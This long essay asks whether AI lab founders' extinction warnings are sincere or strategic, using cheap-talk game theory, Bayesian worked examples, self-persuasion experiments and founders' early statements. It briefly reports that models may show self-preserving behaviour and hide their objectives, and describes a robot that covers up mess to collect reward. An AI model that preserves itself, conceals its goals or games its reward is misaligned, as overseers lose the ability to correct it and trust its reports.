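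Even perfect information might not be enough if people are sorted into only two groups. Belief in AGI's power comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that grouping together different degrees of a common cause generally leaves some of the connection between its effects. There may also be more than one common cause. Some people like large audiences and large claims, and they might be more inclined both to start companies and to make alarming predictions, whatever they think of AGI. Comparing people with the same belief would not remove the effect of that temperament.

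If somebody overcame these difficulties and found that the gap vanished among people with the same belief, that would be good evidence against a direct effect of money on warnings. It would not prove that the belief came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that events can satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. For example, founding a lab might lead a person to believe in AGI's power, and that belief might then lead them to warn. Comparing people with the same belief would remove the gap in that case too. The two explanations can give exactly the same statistics, and the way to separate them is to find out what the founders believed before they founded anything.

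The principle is also about patterns, and it can't settle what happened in a particular case. Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's numbers, if both are ill tonight, there is an 88 percent chance that the food was bad, but they may still have caught unrelated illnesses. In the count of technologists, 98 percent of the founders who warn are believers. The figure is that high because the count assumes that hardly anyone warns without believing. Defenders of the strategic account deny that assumption, so the figure is not strong support for the founders' sincerity.

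### Whether money makes founders louder or quieter

The gap alone can't show whether money encourages or discourages warnings, so it helps to ask people who handle money. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts and investors two days after Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation does not really come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, because businesses and governments would then have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He also said that such attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company courts investors before listing its shares.

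That supports the strategic account, but the same article contains evidence against it. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that investors were "all over the map", and that some feared talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute their holdings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was much more worried about an ordinary software failure than about the end of humanity. A founder who cared only about the share price would have had trouble deciding what to say.

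Most of the richest technology companies say very little about AI causing human extinction. Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, reviewed their leaders' public statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to state explicitly that AI could end humanity. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely asks why more of these leaders don't warn of extinction if such warnings are good advertising.

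AI companies sell different things, so they may not benefit equally from warning of catastrophe. Nvidia already had customers waiting for its chips. A young lab that needs billions of dollars before it has much revenue has to persuade investors that it is working on something enormous, and fear may help with that. Microsoft allows a closer comparison, because two of its executives had much the same financial interest in the company's success. In 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", while its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Something other than financial interest probably explains their difference, though this is only one pair of executives.

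In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. They estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company in the sample mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

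Most listed developers do not warn about uncontrollable AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such warnings are generally good for business. This is much weaker evidence about the companies in this dispute, because the sample was drawn from listed companies in December 2025, when Anthropic was still private. Silence is also ambiguous because, as Saeri and colleagues note, a company may recognise and manage a risk without disclosing it. A company may also disclose a risk for show.

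Companies with a dangerous product have tended to deny the danger. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, recalls a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after which the industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, by contrast, flood the public with talk of potential future risks, Kayser-Bril argues. Perhaps this difference arises because danger makes AI look impressive, which it never did for cigarettes. Or perhaps the people who run AI labs believe what they are saying, and tobacco executives had no comparable belief to announce.

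Founders seem keener on some warnings than others. According to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), several AI chiefs softened their predictions of mass job losses shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic were rumoured to be going public, at a time of growing hostility from consumers. They may have changed their minds about jobs, but if they were responding to money, it led them to warn less. Job losses are a more immediate threat to customers than extinction, so founders could easily have an incentive to play down job losses while warning of extinction.

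### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker faces the same direct consequences for making it whether it is true or false. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines it as plain conversation that is "unmediated, non-binding, and payoff-irrelevant". A warning can make a founder very rich and still be payoff-irrelevant in this sense, because the money comes from what listeners do in response, and they would do the same if the warning were a lie.

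Cheap talk can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on what the speaker says, where the two want somewhat different things. In their model, the listener cannot rely on the speaker to report the exact truth. At best, the speaker in effect reports which of several ranges the truth falls in. The more similar their preferences are, the more information gets through.

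Suppose the danger from AI is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a founder knows the number but the public doesn't. The public wants its level of caution to equal the danger. The founder wants the public to be 10 points more cautious than that, perhaps because the resulting rules would burden rivals. Both are less satisfied the further the public's caution is from the level they want, and they dislike too much caution as much as too little.

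If the public believed exact numbers, the founder would add 10 to the true danger. The public would learn to subtract 10, the founder would add more, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. The most informative stable arrangement has two messages, "low" for a danger below 30 and "high" for a danger above it. The public responds to "low" with caution of 15 and to "high" with caution of 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A founder who knows that the danger is 30 would like caution of 40, which is 25 points from either response, and so has no preference between the messages. The founder prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30, and so has no reason to lie about which range the danger is in.

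If the founder wants 25 or more points of extra caution, the public learns nothing from the warning. Game theorists call this result babbling, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it is the only possible outcome of cheap talk between people whose interests are exactly opposed. If their interests are identical, the speaker can tell the exact truth and be believed.

A founder's public p(doom) of 20 percent may therefore convey little more information than the word "high". Unlike the real public, the public in the worked case also knows that the founder wants it to be 10 points too cautious. Investors disagree about whether fear is good for an AI company, so an ordinary listener can hardly know whether to adjust a founder's figure up or down.

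Founders and the public share a strong interest in staying alive, which ought to make founders reluctant to hide a danger that would kill them too. This interest does much less to discourage exaggeration, because overstating the danger doesn't put a founder's life at risk.

Some false statements carry heavier penalties than others. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end. At the other end, listeners can verify what they are told, so a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Anthropic's share prospectus falls somewhere between the two. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* (2026), the company told investors that advanced models could develop unexpected capabilities and show "self-preserving behaviour". A prospectus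 is a more serious document than a post on X because misleading investors in one can lead to lawsuits. But a company probably has more to fear from leaving out a risk that comes true than from including one that never does, so the law discourages exaggerating risks much less than understating them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* applies the idea of cheap talk to the labs' policy papers. On a charitable reading, the labs believe in the risks and want rules that would bind their competitors equally. On a less charitable one, publishing safety research and calling for international coordination "costs nothing", while the real commitments are the new models and the share sales. This is true of calls for coordination, at least until a government accepts the offer. But safety research does cost money, because somebody has to pay the researchers and give them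 computing power that could have gone into products.

### How far a warning moves the odds

A listener can use a likelihood ratio to estimate roughly how strong a warning is as evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. To update a belief, the listener multiplies the odds before the evidence by this ratio.

A public warning is strong evidence of sincerity only if strategic founders are much less likely to give one than sincere founders. Suppose a founder is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. A sincere founder has a 70 percent chance of giving a warning, and a strategic founder has a 60 percent chance, because warnings attract attention but also carry some risk. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.6, or about 1.17, so a warning raises the probability that the founder is sincere from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

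Suppose the founder also does something that a person without the belief would rarely do, such as giving up a large sum of money in order to speak freely. Assume the probability of this is 30 percent for a sincere founder and 5 percent for a strategic one. Most sincere founders would not do it either, but they are six times as likely as strategic founders to do it. The odds of sincerity therefore rise sixfold, to 7 to 1, which is a probability of about 88 percent. Such an act is called a costly signal because someone who did not hold the belief would find it too expensive to imitate. Whether real people have sent such signals has to be checked against the record.

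All four probabilities are invented, and a reader who distrusts founders may well prefer different values. Two assumptions in the calculation matter more than the exact figures.

One assumption is that the warning and the public sacrifice are independent pieces of evidence once we know which kind of founder we are dealing with. They might not be, because a strategic founder who has already built a reputation on warnings could find the sacrifice worthwhile if it makes them more convincing. If 15 percent of strategic founders who warn would also make the sacrifice, rather than 5 percent, the sacrifice's likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, and the final probability of sincerity falls from 88 percent to 70 percent.

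The more serious problem is the assumption that a founder cannot be both sincere and strategic, when many people are both. A roofer, for example, may want the work and also think that the roof will not last the winter.

Allowing for this changes the result a good deal. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of founder. Those who believe the warning but see no advantage in giving it warn 70 percent of the time, and those who see an advantage but don't believe the warning do so 60 percent of the time. Founders who both believe it and see an advantage have two reasons to speak, so assume they warn 90 percent of the time. Those with neither reason warn 5 percent of the time.

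Before the warning, there is a 50 percent chance that the founder is sincere and a 50 percent chance that the founder has a strategic motive. After the warning, both chances rise, to about 71 percent for sincerity and about 67 percent for a strategic motive. So two people who hear the warning may both be reasoning correctly if one becomes more confident that the founder is sincere and the other becomes more confident that the founder has a strategic motive.

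Suppose the listener then learns that the founder did want the advantage. The chance of sincerity falls from 71 percent to 60, because the motive partly explains the warning. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious of people who profit from their warnings. But 60 percent is still higher than the listener's original 50 percent, so with these numbers proof of a selfish motive doesn't cancel the evidence of belief, let alone show that the founder was lying.

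### Sincere and useful at once

In the last example, the listener had learned the founder's motive. Critics usually know only that a warning would benefit a lab, which shows only that the founder had a possible motive. To show that this motive prompted the warnings, they would need evidence that the warnings depend on the benefit, for instance that a founder stops warning when it no longer helps the lab, or tells investors one thing and colleagues another.

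Without such evidence, it can be too easy to accuse a lab of insincerity. Axios observed in September 2026 that almost every version of the labs' pitch sounds suspicious. A lab that warns of catastrophe seems to be boasting, and one that plays down the danger seems to be hiding something. If a critic would take either statement as proof of bad faith, neither is evidence of it.

Several people think a warning can be both sincere and useful to the company that gives it. David Krueger, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, said that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product, but he still described them as scared. Serazio considers the warnings advertising even if nobody intends them to be, and adds that the industry's enormous bets pay off only if people use AI in every part of their thinking lives, which they will do only if the technology seems extraordinarily good.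 Critics called such warnings advertising before the current panic. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the columnist Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that AI doomsaying was everywhere and that this was exactly how OpenAI wanted it.

Richard Seymour suggests in Jacobin that the belief itself might be useful to a company. If careful people should build AI before careless ones do, the danger becomes a reason for the lab to exist. Seymour writes, "The risk is the justification". A founder who makes this argument to investors is asking for money, but may sincerely believe all of it.

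Whether "it can be both" is a good reply depends on the question. It does answer the question of whether warnings help AI companies, for which the founders' state of mind doesn't matter. That question should matter to a legislator deciding whether to grant the labs the rules they want, because a licensing law that shuts out small competitors will do so whether its supporters were frightened or greedy.

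It is reasonable to accept that founders may believe what they say and still discuss the effects of their saying it, as long as nobody presents those effects as evidence against the belief. Serazio is careful to keep the two separate. The headline of Seymour's article, "AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch", makes the distinction less clear, because most readers will assume that a person making a sales pitch intends to sell something.

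The reply also leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that the financial incentives behind a warning are weak evidence about how far to trust chief executives and almost no evidence about the danger. They want readers to study the arguments about AI instead, which is good advice for people who can judge those arguments.

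A warning can also be both sincere and useful to the company without anyone having mixed motives. Suppose a lab has 20 senior employees who all speak honestly. Ten think catastrophe is a serious possibility and ten think the worry is overblown. If the company quietly discourages the calm ones from giving interviews, the public hears ten sincere warnings and no sincere reassurance, which is the impression the company chose. Coxon's report that executives tone down their language for the press suggests that the selection at Anthropic, if there is any, may work the other way and hold back the most frightened. In either case, a listener could question every employee and establish that all of them were sincere without discovering the selection.

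## Can profiting from a belief make a person hold it sincerely?

What founders stand to gain might help produce their beliefs. Someone who spends years telling investors that AGI will transform the world has an incentive to find the story convincing, and may come to believe it more firmly than the evidence warrants. This founder is sincere, but would have believed something different without the money. Andrew Ng describes much the same effect in people who grow more alarmist as they receive praise, though their reward is attention rather than money.

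### Why believing your own pitch might help

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A liar has to hide the signs of lying, which takes mental effort, and risks punishment if the truth comes out. People who believe the falsehood have no such signs to hide, and others may punish them less for being wrong. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves display more confidence than they have earned, which also brings social advantages.

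This could easily apply to a young AI company, which may have little to show investors except its founder's conviction.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, admires the theory of self-deception but thinks psychologists apply it too freely, because it makes sense only if there is an audience to fool. Suppose a venture has a 35 percent chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, but a cautious person acts only when the chance is above 50 percent. Self-deception could get that person to act by raising the estimate to 70 percent. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent would work better, because it keeps the estimate accurate for other decisions. By this reasoning, founders gain from overestimating their chances only when they have to convince someone else, not when they merely need courage.

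Pinker also reserves "self-deception" for cases where one part of the mind has the truth and keeps it from another. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so founders can hardly be hiding the right date from themselves. By Pinker's definition, an inflated forecast would usually be bias rather than self-deception, though it would mislead investors just as much.

### Experiments on people who have to persuade

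Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people in Munich a ten-minute intelligence test and sorted them into anonymous groups of four. They told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing others, in short face-to-face interviews, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being among the top two in their group, with a small prize to encourage honest estimates.

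Those expecting to persuade someone estimated their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0 percent on average, and the rest estimated 57.8 percent. The correct average is 50 percent, since half the people are in the top two. Both groups were overconfident, but expecting an interview increased the overconfidence by about half.

That result is fragile by itself. One person in the comparison group answered 5 percent, and without that answer the gap is not statistically significant. A second experiment with 400 people was more convincing, with averages of 60.8 and 54.4 percent.

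Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, they gave each candidate a partly random hint about their score, so some candidates became more confident by luck. In the interview, each candidate said only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that chance by about a third of a point. About half of this effect came from something other than the stated number, presumably the candidate's face or voice. Some interviewers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, but a fault in the randomisation made their results hard to interpret. It is therefore unclear whether people with more practice at judging pitches, such as professional investors, would be swayed as much.

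Outside the laboratory, Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated people who overrated themselves and underrated those who underrated themselves. This is only a correlation, so charm might explain both the confidence and the good ratings.

Competitive debating is a closer match for founders, who make claims about the world as well as about themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare and could not research the topic. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that statements relevant to the motion were true, again with prizes for accuracy. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that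 more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did the UK more harm than good.

People arguing for a motion gave answers about 7 percentage points more favourable to it than people arguing against. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in most of the other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. But when they divided money between charities, the two sides did not clearly differ before the debate.

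Listening to the opposing arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow the debaters' differences in belief, and much of the gap on factual questions remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect either. Experienced debaters were about half as biased as less experienced ones on the facts, but just as biased about their side's chances. The tournaments' judges predicted the bias and were roughly right about its size, so debaters as a community apparently still have this bias despite knowing about it.

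These experiments involve small sums, and the debaters mostly wanted to win. Other studies show financial interests influencing beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues review one in which a commission for recommending an investment made financial advisers in a laboratory about 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. They also cite a study in which squatters who received legal title to their land, more or less by chance, came to view free markets more favourably. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes an experiment in which people's predictions of a future price depended on whether they had been assigned to buy or sell, even though they were paid for accuracy. A founder with shares in an AI company is in a similar position to the squatters, though much wealthier.

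### How well the findings hold up

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, ran no new experiment but reanalysed the debaters' original answers in several ways, and the main results held. They also found that people arguing for a motion moved about 9 points towards it, while people arguing against it hardly moved. Schwardmann and colleagues had used the judges as a benchmark and concluded that both sides moved equally, so it is unsettled whether arguing for a motion changes beliefs more than arguing against it. This matters a little for AI because a founder making a pitch is arguing for something.

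*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate experiment that supports the Munich findings. Participants overestimated their test performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could learn more about their results, they also searched in ways that tended to bring good news. Von Hippel was one of the researchers, so this was not a test by sceptics. The effect was also small. Schwardmann and colleagues put it at about two-thirds of one correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 31.

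The average effect among the debaters was about a fifth as large as the effects reported in older laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics, or that journals preferred striking results.

The traditional explanation for such effects is also in doubt. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who freely choose to argue against their own opinion feel uncomfortable about the contradiction and change their opinion to remove it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* reports a test of this theory on 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. People given a free choice about writing an essay against their own view had much the same attitudes afterward as people given little choice. But the attitudes of people who wrote such an essay did differ from those of people who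 wrote a neutral one. Arguing a case therefore seems to change attitudes, but perhaps not for the reason the theory gives. If the same holds in companies, an employee assigned to give an investor presentation may be affected as much as a founder who wanted to give it.

### Three beliefs that money could distort

A founder's incentives could affect several beliefs, and not always in the direction that critics of the labs expect.

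Financial incentives could inflate founders' belief in AGI's power, since that is the claim investors are paying for and the one founders repeat most often. If so, founders' forecasts should become bolder once they start raising money, and should be bolder than those of equally expert people with nothing to sell. Employees who pitch to investors should be more convinced than colleagues who maintain the servers. Hope and fear should also rise together, since both depend on AGI being powerful. This explanation is compatible with much of the common-cause account, but adds that money has strengthened the belief.

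The incentives could instead inflate founders' confidence that their own lab is the safe one, adding to the overconfidence people already have when they enter new markets. This possibility most closely matches the Munich experiment, which measured how people ranked themselves against others. If it is right, staff at rival labs should agree that AGI in general is dangerous but disagree about whose AGI would be dangerous. People who move between labs should soon change their minds about which is safest, even if neither lab has changed. People who leave the industry should lose confidence in their old employer, although they may have left because they had already lost it.

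Confidence in one's own lab also depends on a low opinion of the others, and there the evidence for motivated belief is weaker. A well-known 2015 experiment found that people think worse of others when this excuses their own selfishness. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a slightly different version with more participants and did not find the effect. If anything, participants' beliefs leaned the other way. So it is far from certain that a founder who thinks Google would be reckless thinks so because it is convenient.

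A third possibility is that incentives lower a founder's estimate of the danger, since customers want a reliable product and regulators may restrict a dangerous one. If so, founders should come to think catastrophe less likely as their companies acquire customers, and their warnings should become rarer and milder, the opposite of what the strategic account predicts. This may be one reason Sam Altman's statements about AI risk have changed over the years. If founders have persuaded themselves, and aren't just being tactful in interviews, they should sound calmer among friends too. Jacob Coxon describes executives who are more frightened in private, which sounds much more like tact.

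These pressures can also offset each other. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving soon and a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall chance of catastrophe, or p(doom), is 20 percent. Suppose ten years of running a lab then raise the first figure to 80 percent and lower the second to 25. The researcher's p(doom) is still 20 percent, but the chance that AGI arrives soon without causing a catastrophe has doubled from 30 percent to 60. A constant p(doom) therefore doesn't prove that a person's beliefs are unaffected by money.

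### Companies that select for belief

Conviction can also become common in an industry without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 100 people seek funding for AI companies and 20 of them believe in AGI's power. Investors like large promises, so they fund half of the believers and only 5 percent of the others. Believers then make up 10 of the 14 funded founders, or 71 percent, compared with 20 percent of applicants.

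Hiring can repeat the process. If a fifth of available engineers are believers, and believers are four times as likely as other engineers to join a believer's company, half of its staff will be believers without anyone having misrepresented their views.

Believers who think nobody should build AGI neither pitch AI companies to investors nor apply to work at them. Employees may then notice that their clever colleagues share their opinions and take this as evidence that the opinions are right. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because holding those opinions is part of why those colleagues work there.

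Leaders may also influence what the people they hire believe. Bénabou has a mathematical model of how denial could spread through an organisation when people dislike dreading a bad outcome. Suppose a project turns out to be harmful, and if everyone continues, each member will lose 10, with 2 coming from their own work and 8 from everyone else's. If the others stop, a member who faces the facts can stop too and lose nothing. If the others continue, a member who faces the facts will dread an unavoidable loss of 8, which makes denial tempting. Denial therefore spreads when other people's denial harms you. Leaders' decisions usually affect employees more than employees' decisions affect leaders, so in the model employees end up adopting their leaders' beliefs.

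An AI lab fits these assumptions rather well, since one engineer's resignation barely changes the danger. But the model predicts that employees will avoid seeing the danger, and Evan Hubinger's public warning does not fit that prediction. Perhaps staff deny something narrower, such as the possibility that their own work makes things worse. Bénabou supports the model with case studies of organisations such as NASA and Enron, and notes that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm.

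The mortgage industry offers better evidence. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong examined whether the people who turned American home loans into securities before the 2008 crisis knew that house prices were about to crash. They took mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up what the managers had done with their own homes. They compared them with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property.

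Between 2004 and 2006, the managers increased their exposure to housing, particularly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. They did not sell in time, and their homes performed worse as investments than those of the other groups. Most of them apparently believed in what they were selling. Cheng and colleagues caution that they could not see the managers' full finances, so some managers may have protected themselves in other ways. The purchases also don't show whether the job made people optimistic about housing or optimistic people took the job.

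A similar test for AI labs would compare their employees' retirement savings with those of equally well-paid engineers elsewhere. People who expect either extinction or enormous abundance within ten years have little reason to save for old age. Unusually low savings would suggest that employees sincerely believe what they say, but wouldn't show how they came to believe it. To investigate that, a lab could ask recruits for their forecasts on their first day and again two years later, and ask the same of people who turned down its offers. If recruits' forecasts are already unusual on the first day, the lab is attracting or choosing people who already hold those views. If their forecasts then move away from those of the people who declined, the job is probably changing their minds.

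### Beliefs older than the money

Self-persuasion for profit cannot explain a belief that someone held before there was any profit to be made. The early warnings that Scott Alexander and Sean Goedecke point to seem to express such beliefs. Money may have strengthened these beliefs later, and status might have created them, since a striking prediction can win admiration in a small circle long before anyone pays for it.

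The need to persuade investors can bias founders' beliefs even before they start a company, so the founding date is the wrong cutoff. In the Munich experiment, people became more confident as soon as they learned they would have to persuade someone, before they had tried to. What founders wrote while planning to raise money is therefore poor evidence of what they would have believed otherwise, and something they wrote five years earlier is much better.

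It is probably impossible to show that self-persuasion has affected a particular founder. The experiments detect it by comparing the averages of large groups, and the groups overlap heavily. If confidence follows a bell curve, the two Munich experiments together imply that a random person expecting to persuade would be more confident than a random person from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Nobody can observe what a founder would have believed if they had never started a company.

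Following one person's forecasts over time helps a little. A founder whose forecasts became bolder between 2015 and 2025 may have been swayed by their own pitch, or may have noticed that AI had improved enormously. It would be more suspicious if the forecasts changed along with the founder's interests at a time when little had happened in AI, for instance soon after they sold their shares, though this could still be a coincidence.

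Private messages can help catch founders who are lying, since liars have little reason to keep up the story with close friends. They are less help in identifying founders who have persuaded themselves, because those founders will tell their friends the same thing they tell investors.

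## What did the founders say before they had companies, and what have they said in private since?

Some of the best evidence about the founders' motives is what they said years before they had companies to promote, or plans to start them. There is more of this evidence for some founders than for others.

### Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

Legg and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Two years earlier, Legg had finished a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, most of which is an attempt to define intelligence mathematically. In the closing pages, he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that people who prepared carefully might avoid disaster and bring about an age of great prosperity. He was writing for examiners rather than investors, and the thesis would presumably have passed without the warning.

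Legg gave much the same warning after DeepMind was founded. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked for the probability that badly built AI would wipe people out, he said anywhere from 5 to 50 percent and doubted that anybody had a good estimate, which seems too vague an answer to have been invented for publicity.

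Most of the early evidence of fear at DeepMind is about Legg, and there is much less about Hassabis. His scientific papers from those years are about memory and imagination in the human brain, and he signed the extinction statement in 2023, nine years after Google bought DeepMind.

### Elon Musk

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that building it was like "summoning the demon". OpenAI was founded more than a year later. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but his fortune came from cars and rockets.

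Mark Zuckerberg thought such talk was bad for business. In 2014, he invited Musk to a meeting to get him to tone it down, and brought along several Facebook researchers, including Yann LeCun. Lovely tells the story in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, relying on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI.

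So in 2014 it was far from obvious that fear of AI would help anyone sell AI. The story is weaker evidence about Musk himself, because he had little to lose by alarming people about other companies' main research project.

### Dario Amodei

On October 27, 2013, more than seven years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei met with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit trying to work out how to make a superintelligent AI safe. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser spoke for the institute. Amodei came with Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. The edited transcript is 62 pages long.

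In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander uses this conversation to argue that lab leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. But Amodei was there as a critic of MIRI. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky opens the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing.

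Yudkowsky described an AI that tries to maximise the number of smiling faces rather than human happiness, and so covers the universe with smiling faces. The AI does exactly what its designers specified, and the disaster happens because they specified the wrong thing. Worries of this kind were central to Yudkowsky's case. Amodei and Steinhardt answered, in the summary that MIRI published with everyone's approval, "This class of failure modes seems implausible to us."

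Part of the disagreement was about testing. Steinhardt doubted that a system whose choices had worked 10,000 times would suddenly make one that ruined everything. Yudkowsky replied that 10,000 successes in simulation are a poor guide to the real world, where circumstances differ, and that becoming superintelligent would change a system's circumstances enormously. He gave the example of human brains, which worked well for a very long time until people invented high-fructose corn syrup.

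Amodei granted that people could not tell exactly what was going on inside an image-recognition program, but he doubted that an AI built with such methods would necessarily be dangerous. He thought a capable AI could probably understand the limitations of its own parts. He and Steinhardt also expected that it would not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. He and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get others to support safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

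Amodei did not dismiss the danger, however. When Yudkowsky said that a mistake by an AI rewriting its own code could "twist the future purpose of the system", Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." He took the subject seriously when he had neither a company nor a job in technology. But he was not giving the warning he gives now, and Alexander's "exact same" is wrong about at least one important scenario.

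Amodei seems to have changed his mind before he had a company. In 2016 he, Steinhardt and four others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about the accidents that machine learning could cause. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so covers the mess up. This is much the same problem as the smiling faces, on a smaller scale. The group still preferred to discuss practical failures rather than extreme scenarios.

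By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no shares to give him. He told the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that the safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start. Alexander quotes him worrying about an arms race in which labs neglect safety. Amodei said that everyone at the existing labs thought about safety, but that more organisations would get involved once they saw how powerful AI was. He was hopeful, as he had been in 2013: "Can we make them cooperate as well? My hope is that we can."

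In the same period, Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT, so he was speeding up the race he wanted the labs to avoid. The argument that safety researchers need the most capable models could justify this, but it would also be convenient for someone who enjoyed building them.

Amodei now puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. He has become both more alarmed and much richer since 2013, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether evidence or money changed his view. Evidence is favoured by the failure of some of his hopeful predictions. He had expected examining an AI to be fairly easy, but his company now tells investors that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives.

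In public, Amodei has not put steadily more emphasis on the dangers of AI. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely, who thinks Amodei is the most genuinely worried of the lab leaders after Musk, took the essay as a sign that even he was adjusting his message as his company grew.

### Sam Altman

Altman's statements have varied more than anyone's.

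| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI's situation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Ten months from its announcement |
| June 2015 | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", but there will be great companies in the meantime | Altman was setting it up |
| May 2023 | Signed the statement on the risk of extinction | ChatGPT was six months old |
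| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | The board was about to remove him, briefly |
| September 2024 | In an essay on the future of AI, named disruption to jobs as the only specific downside | Raising billions of dollars |
| August 2026 | OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety | Had filed a draft for a share sale |
| November 2026 | Praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI | Expected to be ready to list in 2027 |

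The statements in the first five rows seem steadily less fearful, partly because of how they are worded. Calling AI the greatest threat to humanity compares it with other threats. Someone who put the risk from AI at 10 percent and the risk from nuclear war at 2 percent could have written the February 2015 post and also said in November 2023 that people would probably survive. The June 2015 remark does not fit a 10 percent estimate, since "most likely" should mean more than half, but the part about great companies suggests that Altman was at least half joking.

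He may therefore have held roughly the same opinion throughout and changed which part of it he mentioned. That would still need explaining, because a person who thinks AI might end humanity is making a choice when he leaves that out of an essay on the future of AI.

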